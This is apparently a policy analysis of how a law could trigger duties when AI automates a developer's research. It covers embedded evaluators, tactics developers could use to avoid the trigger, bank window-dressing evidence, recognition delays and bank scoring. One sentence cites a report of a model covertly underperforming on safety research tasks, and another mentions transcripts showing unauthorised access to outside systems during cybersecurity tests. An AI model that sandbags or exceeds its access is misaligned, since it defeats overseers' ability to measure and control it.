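OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. The pilot that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI may ask them to delay publication. The programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and its stated purposes don't include measuring the pace of OpenAI's research.

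Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, with access that Transluce calls "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic. The entry on METR's pay comes from Bot Mutiny and covers the assessment that ended in October.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
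|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff |
| Control of the report | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce, but it may not publish results on internal-only models |
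| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem for a research automation trigger. Suppose an assessor found that OpenAI's best research model had doubled the company's pace of research, and OpenAI never released that model. The assessor could not publish the finding. It would give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and oversees OpenAI, but no public official would have to see them.

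The assessors can at least tell readers what limits they worked under. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, has a similar right, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential to the arrangement. Readers can see from a list of refusals that something is missing, but not whether the missing records would have changed the result.

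The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does little to strengthen these terms. Its signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). An occasional audit would satisfy that wording, even if no evaluator worked inside the company. OpenAI presents its pilot as a way to meet the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but says the pilot does not meet Altman's stronger promise.

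People also disagree about whether the evaluators are independent enough. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Gyges (2026) answers the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a flat no. He cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants. He adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

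METR's reviews in November weaken the first charge somewhat, since METR publicly criticised Anthropic's wording on the factor of two. Staffing is also a solvable problem. The assessment took the equivalent of about 2.5 people, so a regulator with similar teams at five developers would need only 12 or 13 assessors at a time. But they would need rare skills, which access doesn't replace. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, made this point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), adding that tests should be repeatable.

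The criticism that embedded evaluators lack authority is much harder to answer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas an AI company could end a voluntary arrangement just as its evaluators approached a finding that would cost it money.

### What a statute would need to add

Congress can already subpoena a company's documents, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. That could give legislators the redacted evidence once, but a trigger that applied every quarter would need an agency with a permanent right to inspect. The SAFE AI Act's plan to place government evaluators inside companies could provide this.

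The first addition would be a duty of candour, which would require a company to volunteer any fact that could change the regulator's conclusion. California's SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would probably cover "Not yet by a factor of 2". Under a duty of candour, Anthropic would also have had to tell the regulator that the factor might have exceeded 2. A named executive could sign each report, so that the company could not later blame a misunderstanding between teams.

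Anthropic's warning to investors in its early November stock market filing was franker than its August report. Investors can sue over misleading filings, so the difference is some evidence that legal liability encourages candour. The evidence is weak, because the two documents were almost three months apart and the company's research had progressed in that time.

Inspectors would also need raw data that the company had not selected for them. Suppose a company lists 1,000 experiments as designed by people, but AI agents designed 50 of them. An inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the company chooses the 60, the inspector may find none. Random checks can't find experiments missing from the list, so the inspector should also compare the list with records of chip use. If the listed experiments account for 9 million chip-hours and the records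 show 10 million, a tenth of the chip use is unexplained.

Inspectors should choose whom to interview, with protection for employees who contradict their employer, and should be able to run the company's best internal model themselves. Even then, inspectors would find it easier to establish facts than to interpret them. METR and Anthropic's researchers looked at the same records and remained unsure what the records meant.

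Confidential disclosure could resolve much of the conflict over redactions. The regulator would receive the full evidence, while the public would receive the conclusion, the range of uncertainty and a description of what was missing. ARI's blueprint proposes confidential filings. But a regulator holding every developer's research secrets would be a prime target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and taking away only their notes.

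Penalties must outweigh what a company gains by hiding that it has crossed a threshold. If a company could earn an extra $200 million by delaying a duty for a quarter, and had a one in four chance of being caught, only a fine above $800 million would deter it. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A legal presumption might work better. If a company refused to hand over records, the law would treat it as having crossed the threshold until it proved otherwise, so it would gain nothing by stalling.

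Funding for checks should not depend on the company's goodwill. METR and Transluce avoid one conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies they check, but they can then do only as much checking as they can fund from other sources. A law could instead charge every covered developer a fee and let the regulator choose the assessors. At $1 million per assessor, a team of 13 would cost $13 million a year, or $2.6 million for each of five developers. A developer could object to an assessor over security or a conflict of interest, but not because it disliked the last report. Barring assessors from taking a job at the company for a year or two afterwards would remove another reason for them to be lenient.

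## How developers could avoid the trigger

Suppose a developer spends $2.5 billion a quarter on computing power for research, including $750 million, or 30%, on running AI agents. The law requires a company to devote a fifth of its research computing to safety once agents use 25% of that computing. This developer would have to redirect $500 million a quarter to safety, but it would owe nothing if it could lower its reported share to 24%. The safety work would have some value to the company, so its real loss would be below $500 million, but spending a few million dollars on reorganising its accounts to avoid the requirement would still look worthwhile.

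A slowdown could set a developer back more. If the developer was making progress at twice its old pace, a three-month pause would lose it as much progress as it used to make in six months, while any rival below the threshold kept working.

No developer has yet been subject to a research automation trigger. AI companies and evaluators have documented some of the weaknesses that a developer could exploit, but the claim that a developer would do so deliberately is inferred from incentives.

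| Tactic | Indicator it lowers | Trace it leaves | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test setup | Time horizon, benchmark scores | Researchers use better tools than the testers did | Effect documented, intent inferred |
| Selective survey | Uplift | Invitations don't match the payroll | Changing samples documented, intent inferred |
| Relabelling research as product work | Agents' share of research computing, share of work automated | Product computing jumps without new products | Inferred |
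| Raising old models' scores | Acceleration | Old models got more computing power per task than new ones | Inferred |
| Late test or held-back model | Time horizon, slope of a capability index | Staff used the model before its first test | Late testing documented, intent inferred |
| Pausing agents on the reporting date | Agents' share of research computing | Chip logs dip and recover | Inferred |
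| Moving work to affiliates, contractors or other countries | Computing split, capital share, headcount | Large bills for research services | Inferred |

### Changing the measure

A developer can defend a weak test setup as ordinary practice. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its review, METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a consensus of 1,000 attempts. METR considered such a setup impractical, and nothing suggests that Anthropic hid anything. But if a law had set the threshold at one hour, the result would have depended on what testing budget the developer considered reasonable.

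Surveys are even easier to manipulate. If 60 of a company's 100 researchers say that AI makes them 3 times as productive and 40 say 1.3 times, the median is 3x. But a survey of 18 people that included ten of those 40 would have a median of 1.3x. Anthropic changed the mix of people it surveyed between two models, apparently for good reasons, but another company could make the same change to avoid the trigger.

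Relabelling works because research and product development overlap. Anthropic sells Claude Code to customers, and its own researchers use it, so the company could plausibly count work on it as either. If the developer in the example moved $200 million of its agents' work from the research budget to the product budget, without changing the work itself, agents would account for $550 million of a $2.3 billion research budget, or 24%.

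A developer can lower its measured acceleration by raising an older model's score. Suppose a capability index rose from 100 to 128 in two years and then to 156 in one more year. The pace doubled, from 14 points a year to 28. The company then gives the model that scored 128 better tools, retests it, and gets 132. The earlier pace becomes 16 points a year and the later one 24, so the acceleration falls from 2x to 1.5x, although the newest model's score hasn't changed. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to test every model in the comparison with the same setup.

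A model may also underperform without its developer intending it, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

### Changing the date

The best evidence on timing comes from banks. Regulators score large banks by their importance to the financial system, and banks with higher scores must hold more capital. Most of the score depends on the bank's balance sheet on the last day of its financial year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days, a practice economists call window dressing.

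In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (2018), Behn, Mangiante and colleagues recalculated the scores of 97 euro area banks for every quarter from late 2014 to 2017. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by 2.3 points on average, and by a further 11.6 points at banks that regulators had designated as globally important. Among banks that had to report their scores, those near a cut-off reduced theirs by more.

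These dips were large enough to change some banks' capital requirements. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, studied 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020 and found that the designated banks' scores fell by nearly 20 points at year-end. Each step in the capital requirement covers 100 points. Without the dips, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements in at least one year, and three of these would have joined the list of globally important banks. The 13 banks saved an estimated €31 billion of capital a year.

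Banks seem to lower their capital surcharges by cutting whichever indicator is easiest to cut. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) compared eight designated American banks with 20 others on 13 indicators. Only one indicator, the face value of privately traded derivatives, fell significantly more at the designated banks at year-end, dropping by 13.4% relative to the other banks. A bank can reduce this figure by cancelling contracts that offset each other. If it has agreed to pay a fixed interest rate on $100 million and to receive the same rate on $90 million, it can replace both contracts with one for $10 million. The face value falls from $190 million to $10 million, and the bank's exposure to interest rates stays the same.

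Year-end dips can have innocent causes, such as customers winding down their own positions or taxes that depend on year-end balances. To separate these from the effect of the capital requirements, which began in 2016, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used data from 2010 to 2022 to compare 15 banks that were usually just below a cut-off with 55 that were above one or far from one. Before 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the banks just below a cut-off reduced theirs by 8 percentage points more than the others did, or about €30 trillion in total. Derivatives make up less than 7% of the score, so even a minor indicator can attract a lot of manipulation if it is easy to change.

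Migueis and Peirce (2025), by contrast, report "limited evidence" that banks manage their activities to avoid higher capital requirements. But they looked at whether activities grew more slowly at banks near a cut-off, and a bank can shrink for a few days in December without growing more slowly over the year. If both findings are right, the rules changed what banks reported more than what they did, which would be the worst outcome for a research automation trigger.

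An AI developer could copy the banks almost exactly. In the earlier example, it could pause most of its agents for the last five days of the quarter and use their chips for training. If the law counted only the last day, the measured share might be 10% instead of 30%. OpenAI's shutdown of a training system in July shows that a company can abruptly change how it divides its computing power, though OpenAI did it for safety.

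Holding back a model works less well. Suppose a developer's index rises by 28 points a year, twice its old pace, and a regulator measures progress every six months. If the developer delays testing its newest models by two months, the first measurement covers only four months of progress, which looks like about 19 points a year. The next covers a full six months, and the measured pace returns to 28. To keep the measured pace low, the developer would have to lengthen the delay every time. But even a single delay would be valuable if the developer could use the untested models for research in the meantime.

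A regulator would have more trouble detecting developers' avoidance of the trigger than researchers had detecting the dips in banks' figures. The researchers could see the dips because banks also report in other quarters, and they could compare dozens of banks. There are only about five frontier developers, so a regulator would need detailed records from each one, including figures for the days between reporting dates.

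### Changing the company

Some French firms appear to stay small to avoid legal duties that begin at 50 employees. At that size, a firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and send the government details of its labour contracts every month, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, and estimated that these duties cost a firm about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Even this modest cost produced a visible cluster of firms with 49 employees. Among firms with exactly 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below the limit were also unusually productive, which suggests that some of them would otherwise have grown.

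Clustering below a size threshold can't by itself show whether firms stayed small or moved work elsewhere, for example to contractors. A research automation trigger would achieve part of its purpose if a developer kept more people in its research to stay below the threshold, but it would achieve nothing if the developer only moved its agents to another company.

Moving research agents to another company might not be difficult. The developer in the example could have a foreign affiliate run its agents and bill it $750 million. The developer's own research computing would fall to $1.75 billion, and the agents' share of that computing would fall to zero. Its capital share would fall too, because the bill would be recorded as a purchased service. The developer could also use contractors to reduce the number of researchers on its payroll.

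A developer could also buy AI labour from a rival. The AI Incident Reporting Act's test concerns what a developer's in-house models can do, so on its quoted wording, a company that automated its research with a rival's model might not have to file a report. Testing the company's own best model would not reveal the automation either. The rival would have billing records, though, and would probably be reluctant to sell its best model for this purpose.

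### Reasons to exaggerate

A developer that wants to impress investors, however, has a reason to overstate how much of its research is automated, at least until the figure brings legal duties. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong benchmark results to publish them for marketing and recruitment, while weak results may go unreported. They also point out that if teams of people and AI systems did much better than AI systems alone, the finding could undermine a company's claims about its agents. Once the legal duties apply, a developer may want to report a high figure to investors and a low one to the regulator. A law could require it to explain any difference between the two.

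Companies may also try to use the rules against competitors. A developer with plenty of spare computing power might support a strict duty because a smaller rival could not comply. This is an inference from incentives, but in banking a badly designed measure can shift the burden onto competitors. Garcia and colleagues explain that a bank's score is roughly its share of global activity, so when one bank shrinks at year-end, the other banks' scores rise.

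A trigger that compared developers with the industry average would have the same flaw. Suppose three developers' agents use 30%, 30% and 42% of their research computing, and the threshold is 1.5 times the average. The third developer is at 1.24 times the average, so the obligations don't apply to it. If the first developer makes its share look like 10%, the third rises to 1.54 times the average and crosses the threshold without changing anything. A fixed threshold avoids this problem.

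### Making avoidance harder

Averaging is the obvious remedy for window dressing. In the example, pausing the agents for five days would lower the average for a 90-day quarter only from 30% to 28.9%. To get below 25%, the developer would have to pause them for 23 days, which would seriously damage its research.

There is good evidence that averaging works for banks. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a switch towards quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of American banks' capital ratios. Naylor and colleagues cite a more recent comparison for a different rule, the limit on bank borrowing. EU banks, which could report their position at the end of the quarter, withdrew from short-term lending markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in some other countries, which had to average their daily positions.

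The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal from March, would replace most year-end figures in American banks' scores with averages. Banks would average daily values for derivatives and other items that they can easily adjust, but only monthly values for items that are harder to adjust or costly to track, such as assets without a market price. An AI law could similarly require daily averages for agents' use of computing power, which chip logs already record continuously, but not for figures that depend on surveying researchers, which would be impractical to do every day.

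But averages don't remove the incentive to stay below a threshold. The French headcounts are already averages over four dates, and firms still cluster at 49. Smaller steps would do more to reduce the incentive. The European Central Bank (2023) notes that sudden jumps in capital requirements can motivate banks to lower their scores, and the Federal Reserve also proposes to reduce such jumps. If the safety duty rose by one percentage point of computing power for each point by which the agents' share exceeded 20%, the developer in the example would have to devote 10% of its computing power to safety at its true share of 30%. Disguising its share as 24% would reduce this to 4%, saving $150 million a quarter instead of $500 million.

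Consolidated accounts would stop a developer from hiding agents in an affiliate. California's SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue, and several indicators in banks' scores include insurance subsidiaries. A trigger would have to add up computing power, staff and AI use across the group worldwide. It would also have to count research bought from independent companies, which ordinary consolidated accounts would record only as an expense. The law could require contracts for that research to make the supplier tell the developer how much of the work AI systems did. Records held abroad would still be harder to inspect.

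No list of forbidden tactics will be complete, so a law could include a general anti-avoidance clause that lets the regulator ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to escape the duty. Bank supervisors have a comparable power to move a bank into a higher category than its score implies. Naylor and colleagues found that banks just above a cut-off did less window dressing than banks just below one, possibly because the banks above expected supervisors to move them back up if their scores fell below it. This is only suggestive evidence that discretion can deter manipulation.

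It is hard to prove that a company reorganised to avoid the trigger, because a company that moves Claude Code from research to product development may have a good business reason. A simpler rule would require developers to recalculate the previous year's figures whenever they change a definition or reorganise. If the agents' share was 30% under the old definition and 24% under the new one, the regulator would see both figures and could keep using the old definition until the company justified the change.

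Unannounced checks work particularly well against timing tactics. If a developer pauses its agents for only five days in a 90-day quarter, an inspector who examines one randomly chosen day has a 94% chance of seeing normal operations. For new models, the law could require a test soon after staff first use them, regardless of the date, and inspectors could check the test date against the access logs.

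Records may show that a company delayed a test but not why. Employees often know the reason, which makes whistleblower protection unusually valuable here. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower about the risk report or the documents behind it. A regulator should be able to find this out without relying on the company. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic danger, but it might not cover someone who knows only that a manager postponed a test to avoid a duty. A statute should explicitly protect reports of avoidance. Even then, the protection will probably become less useful as automation advances, because fewer people will be involved in each decision.

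Using several indicators makes avoidance harder, but only if none of them is easy to manipulate alone. The bank studies show that adding more indicators to an average lets companies concentrate on the one that is easiest to manipulate. It would be better to choose indicators that no single tactic can lower together. For instance, relabelling research as product work reduces agents' share of research computing but not their share of all internal computing. A weak test setup can lower the time horizon but doesn't affect how much work staff give the model.

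A developer that wanted to lower its time horizon, computing split and measured pace of progress all at once might have to weaken its tests, relabel its agents' work and hold back a model. Different teams would probably have to cooperate, and each tactic would leave separate evidence. If inspectors had an independent 30% chance of discovering each tactic, they would have a 66% chance of discovering at least one, and would then have good reason to look for the others.

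## The delay between crossing the line and legal recognition

Even an honest developer's duties would begin some time after it crossed the threshold. AI has to speed up research long enough to affect a finished model, and the developer has to complete several models before anyone can see a trend. The developer then reports the trend, an assessor checks the report, and an authority decides whether the developer has crossed the threshold. The duties might start only after a notice period, and a court might suspend them during an appeal. Meanwhile, the developer keeps improving its models without the safeguards the duties would require.

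### How long each stage could take

No government has run such a procedure for AI research, so the table combines experience at AI companies with assumptions. The table applies to a trigger that measures acceleration with a capability index.

| Stage | Shorter case, days | Longer case, days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect appears in a finished model | 90 | 180 | One long training run, plus later training and tests in the longer case |
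| Data accumulate | 180 | 240 | Seven to nine monthly models |
| The developer reports | 30 | 171 | Anthropic's August report |
| Someone checks | 64 | 83 | METR's assessments |
| An authority decides | 30 | 90 | Assumption |
| The duty takes effect | 30 | 90 | Assumption |
| A court hears an appeal | 0 | 365 | Assumption; counts only if the court suspends the duty |
| Total | 424 | 1,219 | |

The length of the reporting stage varies so much because companies report periodically. Anthropic's August report covered 24 February to 15 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report*, and came out on 14 August. A change during that period would have been reported between 30 and 171 days after it happened.

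The range for how long checking takes comes from three METR reports. The *Frontier Risk Report* came out 64 days after METR's assessment window closed, and METR's review of Anthropic's August report took 83 days. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report after about ten weeks, then had to update it because Anthropic planned to revise the report. A statute would need to specify whether such a revision restarts the review period. Checks may also get slower, since Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

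The first two stages take 270 of the 424 days in the shorter case, and improving legal procedure would not shorten them. A trigger based instead on agents' share of research computing might take only 154 days, because chip logs show that share almost immediately. But a high share is weaker evidence that progress has sped up.

### From 15 July to 10 November 2026

Anthropic has gone through part of this sequence under its own policy.

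| Date | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | The period covered by the risk report ends | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| 12 September | Amodei urges AI companies to slow down | 59 |
| 29 October | METR finishes its work at Anthropic | 106 |
| 2 November | Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold | 110 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its findings | 113 |
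| 10 November | Anthropic declares that it has met the threshold | 118 |

If Anthropic's pace had already doubled by 15 July, the company made as much progress in these 118 days as in about 236 days at the earlier pace. With METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for the acceleration, the equivalent is 153 to 354 days. Anthropic's example of a normal year has a 9-fold gain. At that pace, 118 days would bring a gain of about 2-fold, and at double that pace, about 4-fold.

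METR's check accounted for most of the delay, even though its staff had started work at Anthropic two days before the report came out. The July models were nearly four months old when METR published its view of them. Anthropic had already published a system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the one for Mythos 5.2 followed four days later.

The true crossing date is disputed, so the 118 days don't measure how late the recognition was. METR found a crossing by 15 July plausible, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not yet happened.

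The faster pace began in about October 2025, thirteen months before the declaration. But Anthropic's threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up. In its August report, the company was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. If so, the company could have met the causal requirement at some point in 2026 without any visible change in its capability index at the time.

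The declaration was also based on what Anthropic expected rather than on observations of current models. If none of Anthropic's models had yet crossed the threshold, the company recognised the crossing before it happened. But the policy counts expected progress, so the company may have met the threshold when it first expected a doubling, and only its internal forecasts could show when that was.

None of this was legal recognition, because no public authority made a decision. There was also nothing to appeal, so a statutory version of this sequence would probably have taken longer. Anthropic's leaders could act on their own judgement without waiting for a finding, whereas an authority usually needs findings it can defend in court. Amodei called for a slower pace halfway through the 118 days, while METR was still at work, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating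 AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

### Progress during the delay

If the delay lasts *D* days and progress runs at *a* times its earlier pace, the company makes

*P* = *a* × *D*

days of progress, measured at the earlier pace. A fixed legal timetable therefore covers less as progress speeds up. The table shows this for a 120-day procedure, and how short the procedure would have to be to let through only 120 days of progress at the earlier pace.

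| Acceleration | Progress during a 120-day procedure | Procedure needed to limit progress to 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 120 days | 120 days |
| 2x | 240 days | 60 days |
| 4x | 480 days | 30 days |
| 10x | 1,200 days | 12 days |

The formula assumes that the acceleration stays constant during the delay. Cotra argues that it could compound, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. If the acceleration grows exponentially from *a*₀ to *a*₁, progress during the delay is

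*P* = *D* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / ln(*a*₁/*a*₀)

If Anthropic's acceleration had risen from 2x to 4x over the 118 days, the company would have made about 340 days of progress instead of 236. Nothing suggests that it rose that fast, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from rising over the next year.

A statute could set its deadlines partly in units of progress. For example, an authority might have to decide within 90 days or before the company's capability index rises by 5 points, whichever comes first. If the index rises 14 points a year, a 5-point rise takes about 130 days, so the 90-day limit would apply. At 28 points a year, the authority would have 65 days, about as long as METR's fastest check. If the index rose faster than that, the authority would have to decide before anyone had finished checking.

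Delay can also make the evidence harder to interpret. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic warned that as Claude speeds up its work, the company may lose track of processes that then become difficult for any group of people to understand. An inspector who arrives a year late may find complete logs but no employee who can explain them.

### Lower thresholds and forecasts

Since much of the delay comes before anyone can report a trend, a law could set its threshold below the point of real concern. This can make up for a moderate delay but not a long one. Suppose lawmakers want a duty to be in force when progress reaches 4 times its old pace, and that pace doubles every year. If recognition takes one year, the threshold must be 2 times the old pace. If it takes two years, the threshold must be the old pace itself, and the duty would apply to companies whose research had not sped up.

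A threshold of 1.5x would cause more false alarms than one of 2x. METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x implies a standard error of about 0.33. With that error, a company whose true acceleration is 1.2x has less than a 1% chance of measuring above 2x, but an 18% chance of measuring above 1.5x. A company caught this way would have good grounds for a legal challenge, because it could show that the measurement was consistent with a much smaller speed-up.

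A trigger could instead depend on expected progress, as Anthropic's does. The law could apply the threshold to the pace a company expects to reach by the time the legal procedure ends. If the procedure takes five months, a company would cross the threshold once it expected to reach 2x within five months.

Recent forecasts give little reason to rely on this method alone. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. A trigger based on these outside forecasts would not have imposed a duty on a company whose speed-up METR later estimated at about 2x. The company's own researchers have better data, but they also have a reason to forecast a figure just below the threshold.

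A regulator could collect each company's forecasts every quarter and compare them with later results. If a company predicted 1.2x and reached 2x, the regulator could give its next low forecast less weight. This check would take at least a year to work, and a forecast that was too high would still burden the company for something that never happened. In court, the regulator would have conflicting expert opinions rather than a measurement. Forecasts would be easier to defend as grounds for closer inspection than for a slowdown.

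### Duties that start before a final decision

A duty could start as soon as a developer reports that it has crossed the threshold, without waiting for a check or a decision. This would cut at least 94 days from the delay in the shorter case. Companies would also find it hard to challenge a duty that followed from their own report.

But this approach only works if the company reports a crossing. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than 2x, so a duty that depended on a definite crossing would not have begun until 10 November. If the duty had started when the company could not rule out 2x, the private version of the August report would probably have triggered it 88 days earlier, since METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. But companies would then learn to write more confident reports. A developer that admits uncertainty would take on duties that a less candid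 rival avoids, unless inspectors penalise unjustified confidence.

Provisional duties would cover the time between the first serious evidence and the final decision. An authority could impose them if the developer's report or an inspector's preliminary findings showed a reasonable likelihood that the developer had crossed the line. They would expire after, say, 120 days unless the authority confirmed them, because an authority that could extend them indefinitely would have little reason to finish its review.

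A provisional duty burdens a company whether or not it has crossed the threshold, but most of the benefit comes only if it has. If the chance of a crossing is *p*, the duty is worth imposing only if its benefit in the event of a crossing is at least 1/*p* times the burden, or 2.5 times at a 40% chance.

Preserving records easily meets this test, because storage is cheap and the records would be useful in any later dispute. A duty to allocate computing to safety is harder to justify. Suppose a developer spends $2.5 billion a quarter on research computing and must provisionally devote a fifth of it to safety. Over 83 days, the length of METR's last review, the developer would redirect about $460 million. If the review then found that the developer had not crossed the line, the safety research would still have some value, and the law could credit the spending against a future duty. A slowdown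 is the hardest to justify provisionally, because the authority could not give a company back its lead over a competitor.

Developers would probably ask a court to suspend an expensive provisional duty. The law could reduce the risk of a long suspension by guaranteeing a hearing within days and requiring the authority to disclose its evidence to the company. It could also keep the cheaper duties in force while the court considers the others. Otherwise a developer could gain several months just by appealing, and if research had doubled in speed, each month would allow as much progress as two months did before.

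### Reporting and preparing earlier

Continuous reporting would shorten the delay before a change is reported. If reporting periods are as long as the one in Anthropic's August report, a change at a random time happens on average about 70 days before the period ends, and publication takes another 30 days. A developer could instead send test results to the regulator whenever it finishes a model, and send computing records every day. Embedded evaluators could start checking immediately.

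Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a crossing, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 26%. The real figure would be lower, because successive tests share most of their data. The regulator could require two positive results in a row, which would add another month to the delay.

More records don't help if nobody notices what they contain. Anthropic reports searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests for unauthorised access to outside systems. The automated search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. They revealed an incident from January. A research automation trigger would need different evidence, but the case shows that a company can hold records for seven months without recognising their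 importance, and that preparing for an outside check can lead it to look again.

Advance preparation could shorten the later stages without lowering the standard of proof. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that early policy steps are already at least a year behind AI. For drug approval, which typically takes seven to eight years, he suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would justify replacing some experiments with AI simulations, so that they could adopt the simulations as soon as the technology works.

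Lawmakers could prepare for a trigger in the same way, by setting the baseline, the tests and the duties before any company reaches the threshold. The regulator could clear assessors to see confidential data, and each developer could file a plan for moving computing power to safety research. If these steps cut the authority's decision and the notice period to 10 days each, they would save 40 days in the shorter case and 160 in the longer one.

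Some of this work would be wasted if no company crossed the threshold, or if research changed so much that the tests no longer made sense. Amodei says this is one reason Anthropic supported only transparency rules in 2023 and 2024, when premature legislation might have created pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. A regulator could limit the problem by rehearsing the procedure every year on a developer's current data, without imposing any duties. Companies could also challenge the method in court during these rehearsals, when a month's delay would matter less than after a company had crossed the threshold.

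## How finance and public health designate systemic risks

Financial and health authorities already have procedures for deciding when one firm or event endangers everyone else. This official decision, called a designation, gives the firm or event a legal status that carries consequences. International bank regulators rely mainly on a score. A US council judges non-bank financial companies one at a time. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects notifications from countries, and its head then decides whether to declare an emergency.

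### Scoring the largest banks

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores at least 75 of them every year. Its rules, in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, divide a bank's importance into five categories worth 20% each. Each category contains one or more indicators, and a bank's score on an indicator is its share of the total for all banks in the sample:

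indicator score = (bank's amount / sample total) × 10,000

If a bank has exposures of €2,000 billion and the sample total is €80,000 billion, it scores 250 for size. The table continues this example, which the Basel Committee made up to explain the method.

| Category | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, securities issued | 208.3 |
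| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading volume | 836.7, reduced to the cap of 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | 391.7 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | 62.5 |
| Average | | 282.5, rounded to 283 |

The Committee added trading volume after it published the example, but the result would be the same today because payments and client assets alone take the bank past the cap. The Committee introduced the cap after finding that substitutability affected some banks' scores more than it had intended. Without the cap, this bank would score 350. The cap can also keep large changes from affecting the score, since the bank could halve the assets it holds for clients and still score 283.

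A score of 130 or more makes a bank globally systemically important. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* lists the "buckets" that determine how much extra capital the bank needs, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) gives the number of banks in each bucket on the 25 November 2026 list.

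| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The bank in the example belongs in bucket 2. If its risk-weighted assets were €800 billion, it would need €12 billion of additional capital, and moving up a bucket would raise that by €4 billion. Bucket 5 is empty. If a bank reached it, the Committee would add another bucket above it, so that there is always a higher capital requirement for banks that become more important.

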